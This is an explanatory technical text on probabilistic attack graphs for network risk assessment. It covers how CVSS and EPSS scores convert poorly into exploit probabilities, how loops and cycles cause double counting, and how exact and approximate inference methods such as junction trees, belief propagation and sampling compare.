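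The first version of EPSS had 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, daily scores began in January 2021, and version 2 switched to machine learning with over 1,000 variables a year later. Version 3, released in March 2023, used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method in which each of many small trees corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Jacobs (2025) announced version 4 in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* on 17 March 2025, and Wikipedia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* still listed it as the latest version a year later. Jacobs, who has worked on EPSS from the start, reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities each month.

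Tests against observed attacks favour EPSS over CVSS for deciding what to patch. FIRST, which publishes EPSS, compared the two for October 2023, when sensors recorded attacks on 3,852 of 139,473 vulnerabilities. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing 80,024 vulnerabilities. That would have covered 82% of the attacked vulnerabilities, but only 4% of those fixed were attacked that month. Fixing everything with an EPSS score of at least 0.1 would have meant fixing 3,735 vulnerabilities. That would have covered 63% of the attacked vulnerabilities, and 65% of those fixed were attacked that month.

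The comparison comes from the body that publishes EPSS, but independent researchers had found the same weakness in CVSS earlier. In 2014 Allodi and Massacci compared exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities using the case-control method from medical research. They concluded that choosing which flaws to fix by high CVSS score alone reduces risk no more than choosing at random. Published exploit code was a better guide, and the sale of an exploit on criminal markets was better still.

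These results show that EPSS is good at separating the vulnerabilities attackers will use from the many they will ignore. But an EPSS score is not suitable for an arrow in an attack graph, because it is the probability of a different event. The arrow's probability is the chance that an attacker who has reached the preceding node and attempts the exploit against one particular machine will succeed. An EPSS score covers the whole internet, includes the chance that attackers take an interest in the flaw at all, and relies on sensors that mostly detect attempts, many of which fail.

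Suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 0.05 and exists on 10,000 machines, each with the same small, independent chance q of being attacked in the next 30 days. Then 1 − (1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05, so q is about 0.000005, or one in 195,000. The EPSS score is far higher than the chance of an attack on any particular machine. It may also be far lower than the chance that a capable intruder who tries the exploit will succeed, since a reliable exploit might work nine times out of ten. The independence assumption is unrealistic, because an exploit that works on one machine is soon used on many others, but a more realistic model would not make the EPSS score equal to the chance of an attack on a particular machine.

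### Records of past exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. To enter the catalogue, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA created the catalogue alongside a directive requiring federal civilian agencies to fix each listed vulnerability by a deadline.

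An entry in the catalogue is useful evidence that an exploit works outside the laboratory, so an analyst could reasonably give that flaw a higher success probability than a similar flaw with no demonstrated attack. But the catalogue contains no count of failed attempts, so an analyst cannot calculate the probability from it. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence of safety, because attackers may have used the flaw without anyone noticing or reporting it.

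In May 2025 Peter Mell of the US standards institute NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw at some time in the past. It combines old EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since the flaw received its first score:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ),

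with a reduced weight for a final period of less than 30 days. If a flaw has had an EPSS score of 0.05 in each of twelve periods (an illustrative history), the chance that it escaped exploitation throughout is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so LEV is at least 0.46. Mell and Spring intended the metric partly as a way to estimate how many exploited vulnerabilities are missing from lists such as CISA's. It inherits any errors in the EPSS scores, and by multiplying the terms it treats the periods as independent.

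LEV shows how much the period matters. The probability that the same flaw is exploited anywhere in the world is 0.05 for the next month and 0.46 for the past year. An attack graph without time steps does not specify a period, so neither number can be matched to it.

### One chain, several answers

Suppose an attacker must exploit three flaws in a row to reach a database, and is certain to try every step. Each flaw is easy to exploit over the network without a login or help from a user, and each has an EPSS score of 0.05. The table compares this hypothetical chain with a second route to the same database, which consists of a single flaw. That flaw also requires no login or help from a user, but it has high complexity.

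| Rule | One easy step | Three easy steps | One difficult step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Version 3.1 exploitability subscore divided by ten | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Matthews and colleagues' values | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Singhal and Ou's values | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EPSS score used directly | 0.05 | 0.000125 | depends on the flaw |

With the same graph, flaws and attacker, the three-step attack is practically certain to succeed under the version 2 formula, but has a 1 in 17 chance under the version 3.1 subscore and a 1 in 8,000 chance under EPSS. The EPSS result is the hardest to interpret because it multiplies the chances that each of the three flaws will be attacked somewhere in the world, perhaps by three unconnected groups.

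Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that the order of the probabilities matters more than their exact values, because administrators use them mainly to decide which threats to deal with first. This works when the analyst compares single steps, since every CVSS rule in the table ranks an easy flaw above a difficult one. But when routes have different lengths, the order can depend on the rule. Under the version 2 formula, the three-step route is twice as likely to succeed as the difficult single step, so an administrator should block it first. Under the version 3.1 rule, it is only about a quarter as likely, so the administrator should block the single step first. Matthews and colleagues' values make the two routes almost equally likely to succeed.

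The order changes because lowering every step's probability penalises long routes more than short ones. An analyst who wants to rely on a ranking should therefore check whether it changes under several rules. If the same repair comes first each time, the lack of calibration matters less.

### What a sound conversion would require

The probability on an arrow should be the fraction of attempts that succeed when an attacker with a certain level of skill has met all the preconditions and tries the exploit on a machine with a particular configuration. To estimate it, researchers would need records of attempts, including failures, with the details of each target. Penetration tests and exercises on realistic practice networks can produce such records, but public lists of incidents can't because they omit most failed attacks.

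If the true success rate for a class of exploits were 0.4, researchers would need about 370 independent attempts to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They would need a similar number for each combination of complexity, software type, defences and attacker skill that they wanted to treat separately. A statistical model could reduce the total by sharing information between similar combinations, but researchers would still have to test its predictions on attempts not used to build it. Penetration testers also tend to choose exploits they expect to work, so their raw success rate would be too high for an exploit picked at random.

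The analyst has to separate several probabilities that a single score combines. The chance that the scanner is wrong about the flaw being present belongs on the leaf for that flaw. The chance that anyone attacks the organisation belongs at the attacker's starting node, and EPSS may help there as a sign of which flaws attackers are currently using. Only the chance of success belongs on the exploit. CVSS provides little information about steps that depend on people instead of software. Singhal and Ou use 0.8 for the chance that a careless employee visits a malicious website, and suggest obtaining such figures by asking administrators multiple-choice questions.

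Any measured success rate would also go out of date as attackers obtain better tools. Ullah and colleagues reported in 2025 that a system of AI agents had reproduced 428 of 841 recently published vulnerabilities with working exploits, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. This suggests that writing an exploit for a published flaw can cost very little. The system attacked copies of the software that it had set up itself, so the result does not measure how much sooner real attacks begin or how often they succeed against a defended network. The CVSS base metrics are meant to stay constant over time, so a probability derived from them would not rise as exploits became cheaper to write. EPSS scores could rise, but only after the change appeared in the model's input data.

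## How are cycles and shared steps counted correctly?

Even with the right probability on every arrow, an analyst can get the wrong total if loops or directed cycles lead them to count the same attacker twice. A loop is two or more routes between the same nodes, which form a ring only if one ignores the directions of the arrows. The routes share an earlier step, so their chances of success are not independent. A directed cycle is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting node. Bayesian networks allow loops but not directed cycles, and the attack graphs of real networks usually contain both.

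### Loops

The four-node graph of the file transfer server contains a loop, because the remote attacker D can reach full control A through either B or C. The prior marginal probabilities of B and C are 0.595 and 0.49. An analyst in a hurry might treat B and C as independent and combine these two numbers directly:

P(A) = 1 − (1 − 0.595 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.49) = 0.687.

The correct answer is 0.606. The shortcut gives too high a result because it treats the attacker's presence on each route as independent, so it counts impossible outcomes in which the attacker is absent from the route through B but present on the route through C.

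Setting the starting node to 1, as Muñoz-González and colleagues do, removes the error in this graph, because the shortcut and the exact calculation then both give 0.866. It does not remove the error when the routes share an uncertain step further on. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which an attacker who has gained one privilege can try five different exploits to gain a second. Every exploit, including the one needed for the first privilege, succeeds with probability 0.5. The correct probability of gaining the second privilege is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 0.48. Treating the five routes as independent, each with probability 0.25, gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76.

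Homer and colleagues argue that an error of this size could change a decision even when the inputs are rough. They add that a sound calculation makes rough inputs easier to correct, because an analyst who sees a wrong-looking result can trace it to a bad input or an unrealistic assumption without wondering whether the arithmetic is at fault. They also found that routes in the attack graphs of working networks were rarely independent.

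The shortcut's error can be smaller. Matthews and colleagues calculate the probability that an attacker gains network access to a web server, either directly from the internet or through a staff workstation. The exact probability is 0.7104, but the shortcut gives 0.7795.

The shortcut overstates the probability of an OR node but understates that of an AND node. Suppose that full control of the file transfer server required both B and C, and that the final step always worked. The correct probability would be 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 0.417, but multiplying the marginal probabilities of B and C gives 0.292. Because B and C share an attacker, they are more likely to occur together than if they were independent, which lowers the probability that at least one occurs and raises the probability that both do.

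The remedy is to consider each state of the shared step separately, as the coin-toss calculation of 0.606 did with D. In general, if fixing the states of a set of shared nodes Z makes the nodes n₁ to nₖ independent, then

P(n₁, …, nₖ) = Σ P(z) × P(n₁ | z) × … × P(nₖ | z),

where the sum runs over every combination z of states of the nodes in Z.

Each extra shared node doubles the number of combinations, so Homer and colleagues try to keep Z small. Only a node with several outgoing arrows can create this kind of dependence, so they ignore the rest. If a shared node lies on every path to the target, they can also skip each combination in which it is false, because the target is then unreachable. Exact methods for ordinary Bayesian networks also account for shared steps, so loops slow them down without making them less accurate.

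### Directed cycles

Cycles arise because attackers can move between machines in both directions. Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* that attack graphs almost always contain cycles, especially for local networks where any machine can attack any other.

Take two machines, X and Y, with illustrative probabilities. An attacker from outside can enter X with probability 0.5 and Y, independently, with probability 0.4. An attacker who controls either machine can take over the other with probability 0.6. The attacker fails to gain X only if the direct attack fails and the route through Y also fails, so

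P(X) = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.62,

P(Y) = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.58.

A Bayesian network cannot produce these numbers directly. It multiplies one entry from each node's table to get the probability of each combination of states, and with a cycle these products may not add up to 1. Under the noisy-OR rule, X is compromised with probability 0.8 if Y is compromised, and 0.5 otherwise. Y is compromised with probability 0.76 if X is compromised, and 0.4 otherwise.

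| Compromised machines | Product of table entries | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608 | 0.500 |
| X only | 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Y only | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.080 | 0.080 |
| neither | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Total | 1.108 | 1.000 |

The surplus of 0.108 comes from an impossible case, in which X is compromised from Y and Y from X although no attacker ever got in. The tables allow this when both attacks from outside fail (probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) but both moves between the machines would work (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The probability of this case is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108.

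A program might instead start with the entry probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4, and repeatedly update each machine's probability from the latest value for the other. The first round gives the correct values, 0.62 and 0.58. The second gives 0.674 and 0.623, and the values settle near 0.695 and 0.650. These later values are too high because Y's probability after the first round already includes attackers who came from X, and the second round counts them again when it updates X.

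The error can be much larger. If each machine has an entry probability of 0.01 and movement between them always succeeds, the correct probability of compromise for each is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, but repeated updating slowly raises both probabilities to 1.

### Deleting an arrow

The oldest way to handle cycles is to delete an arrow from each one. Poolsappasit and colleagues defend this with the example of an attacker who already has full control of a machine. The attacker could replace its programs with flawed versions and exploit the flaws to gain full control again, which creates a cycle in the graph but gains the attacker nothing. Poolsappasit and colleagues conclude that cycles do not make an attack more likely and that, under monotonicity, an analyst can disregard them.

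The argument works for a cycle with one entrance. If attackers can reach Y only through X, anyone moving from Y to X must have controlled X already, so the arrow from Y to X adds nothing to X's probability. But in the example with two entrances, deleting either arrow makes one of the two probabilities wrong. Deleting the arrow from Y to X leaves X at 0.5 instead of 0.62, because it removes the attackers who enter through Y. Deleting the arrow from X to Y gives the right value for X but leaves Y at 0.4, which is too low.

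Cycles with two entrances occur in realistic networks. In the network that Matthews and colleagues use, an attacker can take over a staff workstation when its user visits a malicious website, and attack the company's web server from there. The attacker can also exploit the web server directly from the internet, through the Apache flaw discussed in the previous section, and use it to deliver a malicious page to the workstations. The attacker may therefore first reach a workstation through the web server, so deleting the route from the server to the workstations would remove a genuine attack.

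Matthews and colleagues also warn against deleting arrows from cycles with one entrance. If a later scan finds a new flaw that creates a second entrance, the updated graph will lack a real route. The missing arrow may also mislead a security analyst who reads the graph to trace possible attacks.

### Counting only first arrivals

In *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), Wang, Islam and colleagues separated the cases in which deletion is safe from those in which it isn't. An attacker can never enter some cycles, such as one where an exploit needs a password stored only on the machine it would open. Every node in such a cycle has probability 0, so the analyst can remove the whole cycle. If a cycle has one entrance, the analyst can delete the arrow that leads back to that entrance, but for a cycle with two entrances, they found no good reason to prefer one deletion over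 another.

Wang and colleagues interpret a node's probability as the fraction of attackers who reach it. An attacker who goes round a cycle may reach a node several times but should count only once. To calculate a node's probability, the method therefore removes all the arrows that leave it, along with anything that becomes unreachable as a result, so that no attacker can leave the node and come back. This doesn't affect first arrivals, because an attacker reaching the node for the first time has not yet followed any arrow out of it.

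To compute the probability of X, the analyst removes the arrow from X to Y. Y then has probability 0.4, and X has 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.62. For Y, the analyst restores that arrow and removes the one from Y to X, which gives 0.58. The deletions differ from node to node and are temporary, so the original graph stays intact.

Using the finished value for X to calculate Y gives a result that is too high. Putting 0.62 into Y's noisy-OR rule gives 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.62 × 0.6), or about 0.623, but some of the attackers counted in the 0.62 reached X through Y. Wang and colleagues' program works outwards from the attacker's starting point and applies the special rule only to nodes in a cycle that have more than one incoming arrow. Each of the other nodes in the cycle has one parent, so the program can calculate its value from that parent in the ordinary way.

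Homer and colleagues point out that the method wrongly combines routes as if they were independent. Suppose an attacker who controls X or Y can always take over a third machine, Z. The probability for Z should be 0.7, the chance that at least one of the attacks from outside succeeds. Combining the correct values for X and Y as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.38 × 0.42, or about 0.84. The method handles the cycle correctly but double-counts attackers at the loop that follows it.

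### Unfolding the graph

Another approach unfolds the cyclic graph into a larger one without cycles, in which no path visits the same machine twice. The two-machine example needs separate nodes for "X entered directly", "X reached from Y", "Y entered directly" and "Y reached from X". X is compromised if either of its copies is true. This gives the correct 0.62, provided the analyst still treats shared steps correctly.

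Homer and colleagues note that unfolding typically makes the graph grow exponentially, so they avoid building the unfolded graph. Their program finds each group of nodes that can all reach one another and first calculates everything that leads into the group. It then calculates the probabilities that the unfolded graph would give by following paths through the group without letting a node contribute to its own probability, and it stores partial results for reuse. Afterwards it treats the group as a single node, so the rest of the calculation doesn't have to handle the cycle. The program also accounts for shared steps, which Wang and colleagues' formula does not. However, Matthews and colleagues point out that its running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case, depending on the nodes and paths within the cycles.

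Aguessy and colleagues build the unfolded structure as a separate attack tree for every machine where an attack might start. They object that deleting an arrow requires the analyst to guess which way the attacker will go. Each node in a tree records the attacker's path. For example, one node might mean that the attacker controls machine 3 after compromising machine 1 and then machine 2. The program adds an attack step only if its target is not already on that path, which rules out cycles. The trees also have no loops when the direction of the arrows is ignored, so fast exact methods can solve them.

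These trees can become very large. If ten machines can all attack one another, the tree from a single starting machine has 986,410 nodes for the machines alone, and there are ten such trees, one for each starting machine. Aguessy and colleagues acknowledge this growth and limit it partly by merging all attacks of the same type between two machines into a single step. According to Matthews and colleagues, the calculation remained efficient only for networks of up to 70 machines.

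The trees also give each machine a separate probability for every path to it. Aguessy and colleagues report only the highest, reasoning that security staff care most about the most likely attack, but this can underestimate the total probability of compromise. In the two-machine example, leaving aside their allowance for unknown attacks, the two paths to X have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so they would report 0.5. This is the same underestimate as deleting the arrow from Y to X would give, even though their model keeps the path through Y.

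### What the correct answer means

Matthews and colleagues read the attack graph as a logic circuit with coin tosses for facts and exploits. This gives a definition that works with or without cycles, because an attacker who starts with nothing reaches exactly one final state for each set of tosses.

The starting point matters when a graph has a cycle. Suppose that both attacks from outside fail but both moves between X and Y would work. The AND and OR rules then hold if neither machine is compromised or if both are. Each of these states is a fixed point, meaning that the rules leave it unchanged. An attacker who starts with control of neither machine can only reach the first. The second is the impossible case that added 0.108 to the Bayesian network's total.

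In this reading, X is compromised if its own entry coin succeeds, or if that coin fails but the coins for entering Y and moving to X both succeed. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.62. The analyst doesn't need to classify the cycle or choose an arrow to delete. Matthews and colleagues prove that for graphs without directed cycles, the definition gives the same result as an exact Bayesian network calculation. It therefore extends the usual meaning of the probability to cyclic graphs and can be used to judge the other methods. In the two-machine example, Wang and colleagues' rule and the unfolded graph agree with it, while repeated updating and permanent deletion do not.

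The definition still assumes monotonicity and a single random outcome for each exploit. If an attacker could retry a failed exploit after returning to a machine, going round a cycle might help, and 0.62 would be too low.

### A fast approximation

Calculating the exact answer by listing every set of tosses is impractical for a large network. An analyst can sample the tosses at random, but Matthews and colleagues propose a faster algorithm that works backwards from each node:

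1. Find the node's parents, then their parents, and so on back to the leaves.
2. If the search returns to the node whose probability it is calculating, count that route as 0.
3. At each AND node, multiply the parents' probabilities. At each OR node, combine them as if they were independent.
4. Start again for the next node, with the graph unchanged.

For X, the search goes back to Y, whose parents are an outside attack and X itself. It counts the route from X as 0, gives Y a temporary value of 0.4, and computes the correct value of 0.62 for X.

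The logic-circuit definition is exact, but the algorithm only approximates it because the third step multiplies marginal probabilities, the same shortcut that causes errors in loops. In the four-node example, the attacker D is a leaf and contributes its 0.7 to both routes, so the published steps give 0.687 for A instead of 0.606.

Matthews and colleagues tested the algorithm's speed on artificial graphs of 500 to 15,000 nodes. With 15,000 nodes and every node except the leaves in a cycle, the calculation took around 155 minutes. They estimate that a graph of this size could represent at least 750 machines with five vulnerabilities each. A company with 300 such machines would have a graph of about 6,000 nodes, which would take about ten minutes in the worst case. Cycles increased the running time by up to about 75%. On three test networks built to resemble those of real companies, with 10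 to 15 machines and between 1,053 and 2,341 nodes, the algorithm took 3 to 12 seconds. Those graphs were only about 5% cyclic.

The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Matthews and colleagues compared the algorithm with an exact method on artificial acyclic graphs of 2 to 26 nodes and found an average error of 0.011. This contradicts their claim elsewhere in the paper that the results for acyclic graphs are identical to those of existing methods. Individual errors can also be larger than the average, such as the 0.08 in the four-node example. The comparison included no graphs with cycles, because the exact method cannot handle them, and all the graphs were far smaller than those in the speed test.

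Matthews and colleagues also reproduced the published results for two examples. The first, Wang and colleagues' acyclic graph, could not have revealed any double counting because its routes share only the attacker's starting point, which has probability 1. The second, the network with the web server and workstations, contains a cycle, and the algorithm matched Homer and colleagues' values. Matthews and colleagues could have tested the algorithm on more small cyclic graphs by listing all the tosses, but they report no such comparison.

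The algorithm also calculates only one node's probability at a time, so it cannot give the probability that the attacker controls both X and Y. That probability is 0.5 in the two-machine example, but multiplying the separate probabilities for X (0.62) and Y (0.58) gives only 0.36. An analyst who learns that X is compromised needs the joint probability to revise the estimate for Y, which should rise from 0.58 to 0.5 / 0.62, or about 0.81.

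## How large a network can be solved, and how accurately?

Once an analyst has dealt with directed cycles, standard Bayesian network methods can calculate each node's prior marginal probability, as well as joint and posterior probabilities. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The simplest method lists every combination of node states. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that a full table for 40 nodes, at 8 bytes per entry, would fill 8,192 gigabytes of memory, and each extra node would double that.

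Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Feng and Guo (2023), in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs*, study the probability that a route of working arrows joins two given nodes when each arrow works or fails independently. Calculating this probability exactly is #P-complete, which puts it in a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This is true even for simple graphs, such as acyclic ones with no crossing arrows and at most three arrows at each node.

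Many graphs are much easier to solve than the worst case. In a chain of 1,000 machines, where each can be attacked only from the one before it, a program can process one machine at a time using tables of four entries. Poolsappasit and colleagues proposed forward-backward propagation, but Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that this method is valid only for chains. For other graphs, the cost depends on how densely the routes interconnect.

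### Variable elimination

Variable elimination removes one variable at a time. The program multiplies all the tables that include the variable, then sums the result over the variable's two states, leaving a table of only the other variables.

Muñoz-González and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network in which an attacker wants full control of host 2. By attacking a host's file transfer service, the attacker can make that host trust another machine, and can then log in from the trusted machine through the remote shell service. Host 1 also has a flaw in its secure shell service. The graph has seven nodes:

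- A: the attacker controls their own machine.
- B: host 1 trusts the attacker's machine.
- C: the attacker has user access to host 1.
- D: host 2 trusts the attacker's machine.
- E: host 2 trusts host 1.
- F: the attacker has user access to host 2.
- G: the attacker has full control of host 2.

The joint distribution is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A) × P(E | C) × P(F | D, E) × P(G | F), and a full table of it has 2^7 = 128 entries. To find the probability of G, the program can remove the other variables in alphabetical order:

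| Variable removed | Variables in the table | Entries | Variables left in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 16 | B, C, D |
| B | B, C, D | 8 | C, D |
| C | C, D, E | 8 | D, E |
| D | D, E, F | 8 | E, F |
| E | E, F | 4 | F |
| F | F, G | 4 | G |

The file transfer attack succeeds with probability 0.8, the secure shell attack with 0.1, a remote shell login with 0.9, and the final exploit on host 2 with 0.1. A has probability 1. The probability of C is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.748. Continuing down the table gives 0.871 for F and 0.087 for G.

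The largest table here has 16 entries. Removing B before A reduces the maximum to 8. The order matters much more in larger graphs. If an attacker's starting node leads directly to 20 machines that lead nowhere else, removing the starting node first creates a table of 21 variables, with about 2 million entries. Removing the machines first requires only tables of four entries.

Finding the best elimination order is also NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb, such as removing the variable with the fewest neighbours. Variable elimination doesn't save its intermediate results, so a program that needs the probability of every node has to start again for each one, and again whenever new evidence arrives.

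### The junction tree

A junction tree stores intermediate results so the program can reuse them. The program works through variable elimination once and turns each table into a cluster of variables. It drops any cluster whose variables all appear in a neighbouring cluster. In the two-host example, this leaves four clusters in a row, ABCD, CDE, DEF and FG, with 16 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 36 table entries. A variable that appears in two clusters must also appear in every cluster between them.

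The program then calculates messages between neighbouring clusters. A message is a small table for the variables that two clusters share, and it summarises everything on one side of the link. The message from ABCD to CDE, for example, contains the probabilities of the four combinations of C and D. After one pass of messages in each direction, the program can calculate the probability of any node from a cluster that contains it. It can also calculate joint probabilities within a cluster, which Matthews and colleagues' algorithm cannot provide. When evidence arrives, the program keeps the clusters and recalculates the messages.

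Time and memory depend mainly on the size of the largest cluster. For k clusters, the largest with s variables, both grow in proportion to k × 2^s. A tree of 1,000 clusters with at most 15 variables each needs no more than about 33 million entries, or roughly 260 megabytes. A single cluster of 40 variables would need 8,192 gigabytes, the same as the full table for 40 nodes.

### Tests of the exact methods

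In 2015 Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the junction tree and variable elimination methods on artificial graphs, because no broad range of real ones was available. In one set, they gave each node a random number of parents, up to two, three or four. They generated 20 graphs for each setting and calculated the probability of every node. With 130 nodes and at most two parents per node, the junction tree took less than 1 second on average and variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. The largest table had about 14 variables (0.125 megabytes) for the junction tree and 23 (64 megabytes) for variable elimination. With up to four parents per node, memory limits restricted variable elimination to graphs of 60 nodes.

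This comparison overstates the advantage of the junction tree. For variable elimination, Muñoz-González and colleagues removed variables in a random order, because Liu and Man, who had proposed the method for attack graphs, had not specified one. For the junction tree, they chose the order with a rule of thumb that keeps tables small. They acknowledge that with the same order, the two methods should need tables of similar size. The junction tree would still be faster for a full analysis, because variable elimination has to start again for each of the 130 nodes. But an analyst who wants the probability of only one target would gain little from using the junction tree.

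The other set consisted of subnetworks of ten nodes joined by single arrows. For graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, the junction tree recalculated every probability in less than a second given evidence that one node was compromised. Building the tree took most of the time in the initial analysis, but a company can do this before an attack. Reusing the tree saved little time in the random graphs, because their large clusters made the messages slow to calculate.

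The favourable result depends on the subnetworks being only weakly connected. If a company allowed many connections between its departments, its attack graph would have more arrows between subnetworks, and its junction tree would probably have larger clusters.

### Loopy belief propagation

Loopy belief propagation avoids large clusters by passing messages between nodes of the original graph. Each message concerns one variable and contains two numbers, one for each state. The program starts with neutral messages, updates them using the messages at neighbouring nodes, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. It stores only these messages and the graph's original tables, so its memory use depends on how many parents each node has, not on the size of the largest cluster. The running time depends on the number of repetitions.

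On a graph without loops, the method is exact and is called simply belief propagation. Aguessy and colleagues use it to solve their attack trees because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. An analyst can also remove some loops first. If the attacker is certain to be present, each initial attack can have its own copy of the starting node, because a certain event creates no dependence between routes. With three copies of A, the two-host graph has no loops.

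Where loops remain, the method combines messages from different routes as if they were independent. Without evidence, the messages that go against the arrows stay neutral, so the method reduces to the shortcut that multiplies marginal probabilities. For the file transfer server in the four-node example, it gives 0.687 instead of 0.606. The error is much smaller for the database server in Muñoz-González and colleagues' small company network from 2016, where the method gives 0.805 and the exact answer is 0.799.

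When there is evidence, messages can circulate around a loop, and the probabilities may never settle. Damping, which mixes each new message with the previous one, makes them more likely to settle, but the resulting probabilities may still be wrong.

In their 2016 tests, Muñoz-González and colleagues used a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The junction tree could solve random graphs of up to 120 nodes with at most three parents each, or 80 nodes with at most four. Loopy belief propagation solved graphs of 3,000 nodes in about 60 seconds, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes. The junction tree was faster for random graphs of fewer than 100 nodes, and much faster at updating the probabilities in graphs made of subnetworks after evidence arrived.

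Muñoz-González and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error: they squared the error at each node, averaged the squares and took the square root. The table shows the average results without damping, for random graphs of 40 nodes and for graphs of five subnetworks with 20 nodes each:

| Chance that a node is an AND node | Error in random graphs | Error in graphs with subnetworks |
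|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0315 | 0.0342 |
| 0.5 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| 1 | 0.0081 | 0.0109 |

Across all damping settings, the average error was about 0.03 or less for random graphs and below 0.04 for graphs with subnetworks. The probabilities settled in every test. In graphs of 100 nodes, they took fewer than 15 iterations on average to settle, and the error was already about 0.05 after five, so security staff could start planning a response before the calculation finished.

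The accuracy tests used small graphs because checking accuracy requires exact answers for comparison. The junction tree could not produce them for random graphs of 3,000 nodes, so the tests at that size measured the method's speed but not its accuracy.

Some methods fall between these two. *Attack Graph Based Network Risk Assessment* (Cheng, Kwiat and colleagues, 2017) compares exact calculation with an approximation that passes messages between regions of the graph, each containing several nodes. Larger regions can account for more of the dependence between routes, but they need larger tables.

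### Small average errors and rare targets

The average error over all nodes can be small even when the error at the node an analyst cares about is large. In a graph of 100 nodes, a root mean squared error of 0.03 could mean that the probability for one node is off by 0.3 and all the others are exact.

An error can also be small in absolute terms but large relative to the correct answer. Suppose an attacker enters a network with probability 0.01 and is then certain to gain two privileges, both of which are needed to reach a backup server. The correct probability of reaching the server is 0.01, but loopy belief propagation treats the two privileges as independent and gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 100 times too low. In a graph of 40 nodes with no other errors, the root mean squared error would be only 0.0016. This may partly explain the low errors for graphs with many AND nodes, because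 AND nodes make compromise less likely and leave less room for a large absolute error.

Muñoz-González and colleagues consider the errors acceptable because the exploit probabilities are rough anyway. But such an error can change even the ranking of threats. The backup server would rank below a machine whose correct probability is 0.001, although the server is ten times as likely to be compromised.

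### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling repeats the coin-toss calculation many times. Each draw randomly sets every exploit to succeed or fail and every uncertain fact to true or false, and a search then finds the nodes the attacker can reach. A node's estimated probability of compromise is the fraction of draws in which the attacker reached it.

This works for graphs with AND nodes, loops and even directed cycles. The program has to store only the graph and a count for each node, and each draw takes about as long as one search of the graph. The drawback is the number of draws needed for rare events. If a node's true probability is p and the program makes N draws, the typical relative error (one standard deviation) is

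√((1 − p) / (p × N)).

For a target with a 0.001 probability of compromise, a relative error of 10% requires N = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1²), or about 100,000 draws. The attacker reaches the target in about 100 of them, and this count typically varies by about 10. The database in the office example, with probability 0.14, needs only about 600 draws for the same relative error. A target with a one-in-a-million probability needs 100 million draws.

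Rare evidence further increases the number of draws needed. The simplest way to account for evidence is to discard every draw that contradicts it. If the observed alerts had a prior probability of 0.001, only about 100 of 100,000 draws would remain, which is enough to estimate a posterior probability of 0.5 to within about 10%. If the posterior probability is 0.001, the analyst needs about 100,000 matching draws for the same relative accuracy, or about 100 million draws in total.

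Sampling is most useful when the graph is too densely connected for a junction tree. *HAVE* (2026), which describes a tool for checking how a host's defences affect its vulnerabilities, uses 10,000 samples on a five-node graph with two routes to the target. That graph has only 32 combinations of node states, so an exact calculation would be easy.

### Advances since 2023

A new sampling method greatly reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare events. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) estimates the probability of reaching each node, beginning with the easiest to reach. When a random search reaches a node, the program saves the state of the search and later starts new searches from there, so a rare series of successes doesn't have to occur in a single search from the beginning.

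If an attacker must complete a chain of three exploits and each succeeds with probability 0.1 (an illustrative number), the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.001. Ordinary sampling needs about 100,000 draws to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%. Estimating each exploit separately, starting from the point the previous one reached, takes about 2,700 attempts per exploit, or 8,100 in total, for the same accuracy.

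The new method allows directed cycles, and its running time on a graph with n nodes and m arrows grows roughly as n × m / ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the maximum relative error. Each run achieves this accuracy with probability at least 3/4, and taking the median of several runs increases that probability. Feng and Guo's 2023 method had a similar guarantee, but only for acyclic graphs, and its running time grew roughly as n⁶ × m⁸ unless the analyst wanted very high precision. For 100 nodes, 200 arrows and an error of 10%, the formulas give 2 million for the new method and about 2.6 × 10^30 for the old one. These figures are not exact counts of operations, but only the new method could be practical at this size.

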